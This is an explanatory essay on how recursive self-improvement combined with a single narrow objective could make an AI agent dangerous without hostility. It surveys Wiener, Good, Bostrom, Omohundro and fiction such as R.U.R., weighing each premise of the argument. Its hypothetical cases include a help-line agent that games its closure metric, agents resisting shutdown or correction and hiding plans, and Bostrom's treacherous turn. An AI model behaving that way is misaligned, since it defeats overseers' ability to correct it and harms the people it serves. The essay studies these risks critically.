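# Recursive self-improvement and single-objective optimisation: how an AI agent could become dangerous without hostility

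## What the argument claims and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system carries out the next round. Single-objective optimisation means pushing one measure as far as possible while giving no weight to anything the measure omits. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians and later AI researchers have worried that a machine combining the two could do people great harm without being hostile to them. The harm would start with a badly chosen goal, rather than with machines revolting against their makers, as in an older fear.

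### An agent with one score to raise

Suppose an internet provider puts an AI system in charge of its help line. The system reads complaints, writes replies, issues refunds and sends out engineers. This makes it an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. The provider tells it to raise one number, the share of complaints closed within a day. That number is its *objective*, the quantity or outcome that people build, train or instruct a system to achieve. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the provider wants, which is working internet for its customers. The provider also lets the agent rewrite its own program.

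At first this works well, because the usual way to close a complaint is to fix the fault. Once the easy faults run out, the agent discovers that it can mark a complaint as resolved without resolving it, and that customers who have to wait ninety minutes on hold seldom reopen a complaint. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what people meant the measure to check. The score doesn't include the time customers lose, so that loss has no effect on what the agent does.

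The agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The agent edits its scaffold, and the edited version closes complaints faster and is also slightly better at editing. That version then makes the next edit. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. If the provider's engineers had decided what to change and only used AI to write the code sooner, it would have been *AI-assisted research*, meaning AI development that people direct and AI systems speed up. An *intelligence explosion* is an extreme form of self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last and capability far outgrows that of humans. Nothing in the help line example makes an explosion likely, and the improvements could just as well shrink with each round until they stop.

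Closing complaints is the agent's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. More computing power, a login to the billing system and staying online at weekends are *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help it close complaints. An agent that schedules freight trains could use the same things. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. *Goal preservation*, an agent's keeping its present objective through changes to itself, may be another shared goal, since a successor that gave weight to courtesy would close fewer complaints. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, even making paperclips, the best-known illustration. If the thesis is right, an agent would not necessarily drop a silly goal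 because it was intelligent.

The agent harms the customers out of *indifference*, meaning that it gives no weight to people's interests except where they affect the objective. *Hostility* would mean wanting harm to people for its own sake, or out of resentment or revenge. Indifference of this kind does not require an inner life. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and give chess programs as a modest example.

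### The five premises

Replace the help-line agent with a far more capable one and the argument comes down to five premises.

1. The agent can improve itself or build an improved successor.
2. Its objective omits things that people value.
3. More capability pushes the objective further, past the point where a higher score still means a better result for people.
4. Resources, continued operation and an unchanged objective all help with nearly any goal, so the agent will tend to secure them.
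5. People come to harm as a side effect, because they need the same resources, or could interrupt the work, or depend on something the objective omits.

Experiments on systems that edit their own code and measurements inside AI laboratories can test the first premise, but both are easy to overinterpret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, cautions that a better component need not make the whole system better at research, and that a growing share of work done by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each improvement feeds the next.

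The second premise is almost trivially true, since nobody can write down everything they care about. But an omission does harm only if the omitted thing competes with the score for time, money or attention. The help-line agent's score also leaves out the price of copper, for example, and the agent's work doesn't affect that price. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out the conditions under which an optimiser drives an omitted quantity down, and controlled experiments to check whether real AI models do so.

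People probably disagree about the third premise more than any other. A more capable agent is better at finding loopholes, but it is also better at working out what the provider meant by "closed". Defenders of the argument reply that an agent can know what somebody meant without giving weight to it. That seems logically right, but it leaves open whether training leads actual systems to give weight to what people mean. We can find out only through experiments that compare weaker and stronger models on the same objective.

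For the fourth premise, mathematics can show that an ideal optimiser would benefit from staying switched on, but experiments and incident reports are needed to find out whether existing language models act on that benefit. The fifth premise can be tested at small scale by studying incidents in which agents damaged outsiders. Nobody can test it at the scale of a catastrophe, so the case there rests on the other four premises and on extrapolation. Thought experiments can show that the premises are consistent with one another. Fiction and surveys are evidence of what people imagine and believe, but they do not test any of the premises.

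### Wiener, Good and the seed AI

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, described the problem of the objective in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. The printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), starts with machines that played checkers. Such a machine scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, including pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games, and worked out which weights were most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

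Wiener took this as a refutation of the common view that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He also thought that people could lose control of a machine no cleverer than they were if it worked faster, because criticism is useless once the machine has finished. One of his examples is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from a war game, since real wars could not supply its training, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive. He therefore advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The same article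 compares intelligent machines with clever slaves, which is closer to the fear of revolt, but neither example depends on that comparison.

The idea of self-improvement has a separate origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins this strand with Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected learning machines to surpass human powers before long and eventually take control. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, described how this could happen. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM lecture, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought the explosion could end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good's early account of the explosion therefore already linked self-improvement to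 the choice of objective.

The better-known statement of the argument is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. His tone is hopeful, and he opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

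His deduction supports one better machine, and perhaps a second, but not an explosion. An explosion also requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-amplifying progress on this basis. Progress amplifies itself only when a small gain in AI research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. On this account, the threshold for an explosion depends on the whole research process, including the delay between making a discovery and using it, rather than on a particular level of intelligence.

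Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described a system that could start such a process. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defines a *seed AI* as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He calls the growth of human culture weak self-improvement, because knowledge accumulated faster and faster over history while the brains producing it stayed roughly the same. Self-improvement in a seed AI would be strong, because the gains would also improve the system producing them.

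Yudkowsky was more careful about speed than the idea's reputation suggests. In his account, human programmers would do nearly all the improving at first, and one round of self-improvement might make a second possible but not a third. Because human culture is a case of weak self-improvement, strong self-improvement could be slower than human culture was at first and faster later.

### Three things now called self-improvement

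Whether the first premise is already true depends on what "improve itself" means, and companies define it differently. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that some companies count any feedback from AI into model development as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that develops models fully autonomously.

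AI-assisted research has satisfied the loose definition for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design among the weak loops already operating. The present situation looks much like one of the stages Yudkowsky listed in 2002, in which the AI does a significant portion of the work but progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their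 new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

An agent can also edit its own scaffold without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) calls this "recursive self-design" only when it meets certain conditions, including that an edited version which survives can serve as the starting point for later rounds. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets stuck on a test that fails at random and writes a small script to isolate the fault, which gives it a new tool. Edits like this can widen the range of fixes the agent can make. However, the paper argues that the weights still limit how far the agent can improve, and that improvement without limit would require changing the weights or the architecture and developing the means of evaluation alongside them.

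In its strongest sense, recursive self-improvement means a system that builds its successor without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes it as AI systems doing much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. The system could be either one program rewriting its own source code or a large collection of agents, automated tests and data centres. Sarma and colleagues know of no disclosed system that designs its own successors. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is nonsense, because a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a stronger objection to complete independence than to an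 arrangement in which people go on making the chips while AI systems take over the research.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio asks at length what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Genewein and colleagues use the word to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. The five premises need no stronger meaning, but they do need an answer to who decides which changes to keep, and by what standard. Confusing the three meanings can lead people to overstate either the danger or the progress made. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, accepts that letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight would be a bad idea, but complains that fear of this narrow case is spreading to every use of AI to improve AI. Enthusiasts make the same mistake when they take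 a rise in AI-written code as proof that the strongest kind of recursive self-improvement has arrived.

### Why the combination is worse than either part

A narrow objective can do damage without any self-improvement. The bottle factory ran on a fixed program and still ruined its owner. A system could also improve its own code repeatedly while people check each result against many standards and revise any standards that turn out badly. The research literature treats the two conditions as separate almost by definition. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. They remark that both headings take the objective as given and that neither records whether it is still the right one. A self-improvement loop can therefore count as a complete success in their scheme while pursuing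 the wrong objective.

Combining self-improvement with a single objective makes matters worse partly through speed. Six months was already too long for the owner of the bottle factory, and a system that gets faster between inspections leaves less time to notice a mistake. The other reason is that a self-editing agent uses its score to choose its edits as well as its actions. Suppose the help-line agent compares two versions of itself, one that asks the customer whether the connection works before closing the complaint and one that skips the question. The second scores higher, so the agent keeps it, and the bad behaviour becomes part of the design from which every later version descends.

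Correction also gets harder. With a fixed program, the provider can replace the score. An agent that judges every proposed change by its present score will rate the replacement badly, which gives it a reason to refuse the change if it can. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential case to be a closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better", because the system then also changes the standard an outsider might have used to spot the error.

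A serious objection is that self-improvement needs a good measure of improvement, so an agent relying on a bad proxy may not improve enough to become dangerous. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall because good enough feedback will not scale fast enough, and Chen and colleagues observe that the gains so far have been strongest where the checks were most reliable. An agent that selects its edits by how many complaints are closed should get very good at closing complaints, but it is hard to see why this would make it a better scientist.

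The argument can avoid this objection because an agent's abilities and its objective need not come from the same measure. A company can train a system on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and then give it a goal that no program can check. The system would then use abilities developed under a sound measure to pursue a poorly measured goal. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training with checkable answers, but he doubts that this progress brings the other abilities self-improvement would need, such as recognising that a line of research has failed and starting again. If he is right, self-improvement stalls before the faulty objective matters much, and the danger is closer to that of the bottle factory.

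## Thought experiments about an agent with one goal

Philosophers who defend the argument usually suppose that self-improvement does not stall, give the resulting agent a goal that sounds harmless, and ask what it would do.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He imagines that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goals of one, so that its only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom tells the story in two brief passages and leaves out most of the steps.

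An agent whose only goal is to maximise paperclips might begin with quite ordinary steps. If it had roughly human intelligence, it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start making them, according to the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*. To do this, it would need a reasonably accurate picture of shops, wages and wire, and the ability to carry out plans that take months. Its goal would also have to refer to paperclips in the world rather than to its own count of them. In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro points out that a chess robot whose goal is to maximise an internal count of its wins has no need to play chess, since it can just raise the count. A paperclip agent with the same flaw might tamper with its counter and leave the planet alone, although it could still seize resources to protect the counter.

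Next, the agent improves itself. It would have to believe that a cleverer version would make enough extra paperclips to justify the time spent on research. It would also have to be able to do that research and check that the new version still had paperclips as its goal. For the story to end with a superintelligence, the gains would have to continue over many rounds. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* treats this intelligence explosion as the most important part of the story. But it also describes a route without one, in which people have already automated so much of society that an agent of modest general ability can take over the rest with some narrow trick.

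At some point the agent's plans would alarm people, who would try to switch it off. To avoid this, the agent would have to foresee it, work out that a shutdown means fewer paperclips, and be able to hide its plans or overpower anyone who objected. Bostrom thought that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, which could only exchange text with its handlers, might persuade them to release it.

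The last step requires physical technology as well as intelligence. To turn most of the planet into paperclips, the agent would need something like molecular manufacturing, which builds objects molecule by molecule, and to continue into space it would need self-replicating probes. It would also have to be strong enough that no government or rival AI could stop it, and to conclude that seizing land and metal yields more clips than buying them. People would then die because they depend on the same planet and the agent gives their survival no weight.

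The thought experiment uses paperclips because, according to LessWrong, nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they might about curing cancer. Yudkowsky, whom LessWrong credits with first mentioning the idea, has since said that he intended a different lesson from the one many readers took. Those readers imagine people who ask for paperclips and get far too many. Yudkowsky meant that people might try to give an AI one goal while its internal processes settled on another, which would look completely arbitrary to them. More careful wording of the objective helps prevent only the first problem.

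Bostrom still argued in the same paper that the overall risk would be smallest if people built a superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect them against other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

A goal in pure mathematics can lead to similar harm. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. (The hypothesis is an unproved conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers.) This agent would have to believe that more computing power would help it find a proof, and it would need most of the paperclip agent's abilities. Unlike a mass of paperclips, a proof takes up no room, and mathematicians would welcome it, so all the harm would come from how the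 agent pursued it.

In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents. He saw the ultimate risk in goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful, because the slightest accident of careless design could then put the machines' goals ahead of people's.

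### Why different goals lead to the same steps

The paperclip agent and the Riemann agent have entirely different goals, yet both end up taking over the Earth. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) tries to explain why. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro uses the chess robot as the example in his lecture.

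If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it plays better in every later game. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to improve themselves, and to treat any barrier against self-modification as a problem to solve. A robot that could not change its own code might build another machine to do the forbidden computation.

Because a change to an agent's goals affects everything it does afterwards, a bad change can do great harm. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist talks into burning books. Judged by the goals the agent has when it decides, this is about the worst change it could make, so he expected agents to state their goals explicitly and guard them. He allowed for a few odd exceptions. In a conflict, for example, an indifferent agent might add a desire for retaliation to its goals and let its opponent see this, as a deterrent. It would then have acquired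 something like vengefulness for purely practical reasons.

It is easier to explain why a chess robot would try to stay in operation, since it cannot play chess once someone switches it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this and explaining it to his friends. Resources such as space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and the agent has no reason to consider who else is using them unless its goal supplies one.

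Omohundro also tried to show that an agent with inconsistent goals would make them consistent. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles for ever, paying for each trip and ending up no better off by its own standards. An agent that avoids every such trap behaves as though it gave each outcome a score, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. He thought a self-improving agent would look for such inconsistencies in itself and remove them.

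If so, self-improvement would turn almost any agent into a maximiser, whatever its builders intended. Bostrom was less convinced that agents would change that much. An agent that never meets anybody clever enough to exploit it loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort. Consistency alone also doesn't make an agent single-minded, because a utility function can give weight to many things at once.

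That reservation comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which presents a more cautious version of Omohundro's idea. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would normally call that a drive. For the same reason, the argument doesn't require a drive to dominate, which critics often say machines lack. Bostrom claimed only that instrumental convergence was likely, and for many intelligent agents rather than all. Mathematicians have since turned parts of this reasoning into theorems.

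Bostrom's wording allows for exceptions, and he lists many. Survival helps an agent only if its goal extends into the future, and a program that can copy itself may lose nothing when one copy disappears. An agent might change its own final goal to make its promises credible, or to free the storage taken up by a part it expects never to use. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it requires. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom was confident that an agent would value its own improvement very highly in at least one special case, where its goals are more or less unlimited and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. The paperclip maximiser fits this description, but not every agent does. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals that would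 work against growth, such as using as few resources as possible.

Self-improvement and goal preservation can also conflict. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers*, a 2025 essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, repeats an argument that Peter Salib, one of its co-authors, made the year before. Like people who build AI today, an AI that builds a more powerful successor cannot be sure that the successor will share its goals, so a rational AI might decide not to build one. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* similarly concludes that a paperclip AI might restrain itself from gathering power. The article acknowledges that this conclusion fails if the AI can improve without rewriting itself or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. The conclusion also seems weaker for small edits that an agent can test one at a time. Goal preservation would therefore probably slow a careful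 agent down, by an amount that depends on how well it could check its successors.

### Intelligence and foolish goals

The agent in these thought experiments already has an arbitrary goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence would not necessarily make it give up that goal. Many people find this hard to accept, because turning the Earth into paperclips seems extremely stupid, and one might expect a mind more intelligent than any human to recognise that.

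Bostrom's answer depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and still go on making paperclips. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, but he still leaves its designers to specify its original motives.

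The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation, however. Even if certain moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override that motive, or it might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

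Understanding what people meant would not by itself make an agent safe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making people smile, an example that the legal scholar John Danaher discusses in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The AI could tell jokes, but it would be more efficient to paralyse everyone's face in a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. The AI may know that nobody wanted this. Bostrom thinks it might use that knowledge to appear obedient until it was too strong to stop, and then change its behaviour, which he calls a treacherous turn. Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the example assumes a style of AI that developers need not follow.

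The orthogonality thesis can't settle that dispute. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Stuart Armstrong's *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version, closer to engineering. Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

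Neither version is evidence about which goals people will give an AI. AI Frontiers objects that the classic arguments for catastrophe rely on a stronger assumption, that an AI's goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for humanity. Most possible arrangements of steel across a river would collapse, but most bridges stay up because engineers do not pick designs at random. Whether AI developers can choose goals as reliably as engineers choose bridge designs depends on training methods, and reasoning about possible minds cannot settle it.

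### Limited goals and "good enough"

Perhaps the problem is the phrase "as many as possible", and the programmers should have asked for a fixed number. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and, in *Superintelligence*, one that has to make a million. Such an agent seems sure to stop when it has finished.

Bostrom thinks an agent told to make a fixed number of paperclips might not stop when it reaches that number. A sensible agent never assigns zero probability to having miscounted, so it can always raise its chance of success a little by counting again or making a few spare clips. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. After one inspection, it puts the probability of an uncorrected mistake at 1 in 10,000, and a second inspection would reduce this to 1 in a million. The second inspection is then worth 0.000099. A third would be worth far less, but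 if inspecting has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, any gain is reason enough to continue. So it builds better instruments, and then computers to check its reasoning about the instruments. In the version that AI Frontiers retells, it ends up converting the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

Bostrom makes clear that the example depends on there being no penalty for inspections. If each inspection carries a penalty of even 0.001 on the same scale, the second is no longer worthwhile, and in general the agent stops when another check would gain it less than the penalty. A large enough penalty for using resources would therefore save the solar system, but it would not protect anything the penalty leaves out. An agent penalised for using electricity but not river water will be careful only with the electricity, which is the second premise of the argument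 on a smaller scale.

The programmers could also tell the agent to stop at "good enough", say once it is 95 per cent sure that it has succeeded. It then has no reason to count again. According to IEET, Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95 per cent in a way that people would find sensible. The rule does permit a harmful plan, such as building a factory the size of a continent, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to choose one, as maximising does. An agent that accepts the first adequate plan it finds would more likely choose something modest, such as ordering some wire. Self-improvement weakens the safeguard, because building a successor that maximises would also satisfy the rule, and the rule gives the agent no reason to avoid this.

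### Bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned in 2019 whether anybody needs such an agent. He argued that highly capable AI could instead consist of many services, each with a bounded job, such as translation. A system could translate better than any human without needing control of a power station, because its job ends when it delivers the text.

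Drexler's proposal also covers self-improvement. AI services can do the work of developing new AI services, so AI research could speed up with each round while people chose what to develop, and no single agent would have to rewrite itself in pursuit of a goal. AI could then contribute heavily to its own improvement, much as the first premise requires, without trying to acquire resources and keep itself running, as the fourth premise describes.

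Bostrom had already accepted in 2003 that specialised superintelligences, which can think only about a restricted set of problems, may be feasible, but he expected a general one to be capable of making its own plans. A more practical reply to Drexler is that customers want somebody to coordinate the services. To run a factory with them, a manager has to decide which service to call, in what order, and what to do when one fails, and it would be convenient to hand those decisions to an AI system too. Software that makes a language model call one tool after another until it reaches a goal already turns bounded parts into an agent. Drexler's proposal is good evidence that capable AI can exist without a maximiser, but it gives less reason to expect that companies will stop at services, and they are already building agents.

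### Systems that learned from human text

The paperclip maximiser is also a poor match for the AI that companies have built. An essay in AI Frontiers points out that the classic arguments date from a time when the most advanced machine learning did things like rank search results. Language models learned by imitating human text, and the essay argues that their goals therefore tend to be roughly human. They also became excellent at reasoning, apparently without becoming maximisers of anything. Salib and his co-authors find it hard to imagine GPT-5 recounting the paperclips it had fetched for a user until it had consumed the world.

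Their caveat may matter more by now than their main argument. Goals that a model picked up by imitation could drift in the second phase of training that reasoning models go through, which optimises long chains of reasoning to produce correct answers that a program can check. AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies that people sometimes could not understand, was trained in a similar way. The essay appeared in May 2025, and if Salvaggio is right about how much recent progress such training explains, the caveat applies to a good part of what current models can do. It also makes Yudkowsky's version of the story more relevant than Bostrom's, since training could produce a goal that nobody had asked for. Experimenters have begun to test whether models trained in this way improve one measure at the expense of everything else.

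Human-like goals would not make a system harmless. People have human goals, and according to the essay, their competition for scarce resources leads to everything from petty crime to global war.

### From coherent to likely

The paperclip maximiser is a consistent counterexample to the natural assumption, with which Omohundro opened his 2008 paper, that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. One such counterexample is enough to refute the assumption as a general rule. The objections about limited goals, services and human text concern other kinds of AI, for which the story would not come true, and don't show a contradiction in the story itself.

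The likelihood of the story depends on how likely its conditions are to occur together. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) argues that AI catastrophe is easy to imagine, but that a lot would have to go wrong, consistently, for it to happen. Suppose the story needs five conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance of all five is then about 33 per cent. It rises to 95 per cent if each has a 99 per cent chance, and falls to about 1 in 3,000 if each has a 20 per cent chance. The thought experiment is equally compatible with all these figures. The calculation can also understate the risk of disaster, because it covers only one route and there may be others. In a 2024 analysis summarised by AI Frontiers, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought it vastly overstated to call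 catastrophe the default.

Danaher says in his IEET article that he doesn't know what to make of Bostrom's replies to critics. Outlandish possibilities may or may not become probable once an advanced AI exists, and it is hard to say what standard of possibility the debate should use. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's side to religious philosophers who answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. The treacherous turn gives the comparison force because, if a deceptive agent would behave well in every test, good behaviour in tests can never be strong evidence against the danger, and the claim becomes very hard to refute. The argument's implications for weaker agents, which cannot yet deceive their testers, are easier to test. If the argument is right, some of those agents should already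 exploit their scores, gather resources they don't need for the task or interfere with attempts to stop them.

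## Fears of machine revolt and how they differ

An agent that interferes with attempts to stop it looks like a rebel, and people were telling stories about rebellious machines long before anyone built a computer. In the typical story, machines attack people out of resentment or a desire to rule. Somebody who expects this will look for signs of anger, and may hope to prevent the attack by treating machines well. If the danger comes from a badly chosen objective, good treatment may not help.

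### From Butler to Asimov

*Darwin Among the Machines* (Butler, 1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, is one of the earliest warnings about machines taking over, but it describes no revolt. Samuel Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. They evolve because people keep and improve the useful ones, so human choice does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Butler is partly joking, and a footnote identifies the bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ. But he follows the idea to a world in which machines can regulate themselves and people are the inferior race.

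Butler's machines have no jealousy, greed or ambition. He expects them to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. People lose control by becoming dependent, as more and more of them spend their lives tending machines. The only war in the letter is Butler's proposal that people destroy every machine at once. He adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

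Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot" to English, depicts a robot revolt. Čapek's robots are artificial people, made in a factory from a substance like living tissue. They do much of the world's work, and governments use them as soldiers. Once they organise, they declare humanity their enemy. Their manifesto orders every robot to kill all people, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work. When they storm the factory, they spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

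The characters disagree about why the robots revolt. Radius, the robot who leads the attack, complains less about hardship than about rank. He says that people only give orders, while robots are stronger and more skilful, and he wants to be master over people. Dr Gall, a scientist at the factory, blames himself for secretly changing the "irritability" of a few hundred robots. Helena, the manager's wife, had asked him to give them souls, hoping that robots who were more like people wouldn't hate humans. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that Gall changed only one robot in a million, and blames the number of robots, which rose with demand. Helena had also saved Radius from the mill where the factory destroys defective robots, but he attacked anyway, so even in this play kindness is not a reliable remedy.

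Some of the harm in the play involves no hatred. Births stop because people have become superfluous, while generals and manufacturers keep ordering robots. After the revolt, the robots dig up a billion tons of coal in a year and run nine million spindles day and night, until they have no room for what they have made. When Alquist asks whom it is for, Radius answers that they had thought it was for future generations, but the robots cannot reproduce. Rather like the paperclip maximiser, they are producing things that nobody will use.

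Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and science fiction writer, began reading the genre in the 1930s. In a passage reproduced on a University of Michigan page, he complains of reading over and over that "robots were created and destroyed their creator". According to an essay on technophobia hosted by Aberystwyth University, he named the fear behind this plot the *Frankenstein complex*, "the unreasoning human fear of robots". The name is a little unfair to Mary Shelley, whose 1818 novel has the creature turn violent only after its maker abandons it and other people reject it. Popular films made the creature look evil from the start.

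Asimov thought robots would have safeguards like any other artefact, just as knives have hilts and pressure cookers have safety valves. In 1942 he set these out as the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm, it must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The laws remove revolt from his stories but not the problem of specifying a robot's objective. Asimov was relieved to find "just enough ambiguity" in their sixty-one words to keep supplying him with plots. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, calls the laws "a storytelling device" in the university's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

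### What the public fears

Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave looked for common patterns in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) describe four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming redundant, for example, and the hope of a much longer life with the fear of losing one's identity. They pair the fear of an uprising with the hope of using AI to gain power over others. On this account, people fear an uprising partly because they want a kind of power they may not be able to control. Their uprising category covers any AI that turns against people, whatever the reason, so it includes both Radius and the paperclip maximiser.

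The two researchers then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to find out how many people share these hopes and fears. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Among respondents, 44 per cent were familiar with the survey's statement about an uprising, 45 per cent were concerned by it and 7 per cent were excited by it. It seemed likely to come true to 30 per cent and unlikely to 16 per cent. In each age group, between 20 and 23 per cent expected to feel its effects in their lifetime. Two less dramatic fears each worried slightly more people, at 51 per cent. One was that people would rely too much on machines and lose their jobs and relationships to them, and the other was that people would come to prefer AI's company to one another's.

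These figures are weaker evidence of a fear of revolt than the label "uprising" suggests. Respondents judged a statement that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, which did not mention machines rebelling against people. A respondent could find that worrying while thinking of angry robots, a carelessly specified objective or a company with too much power.

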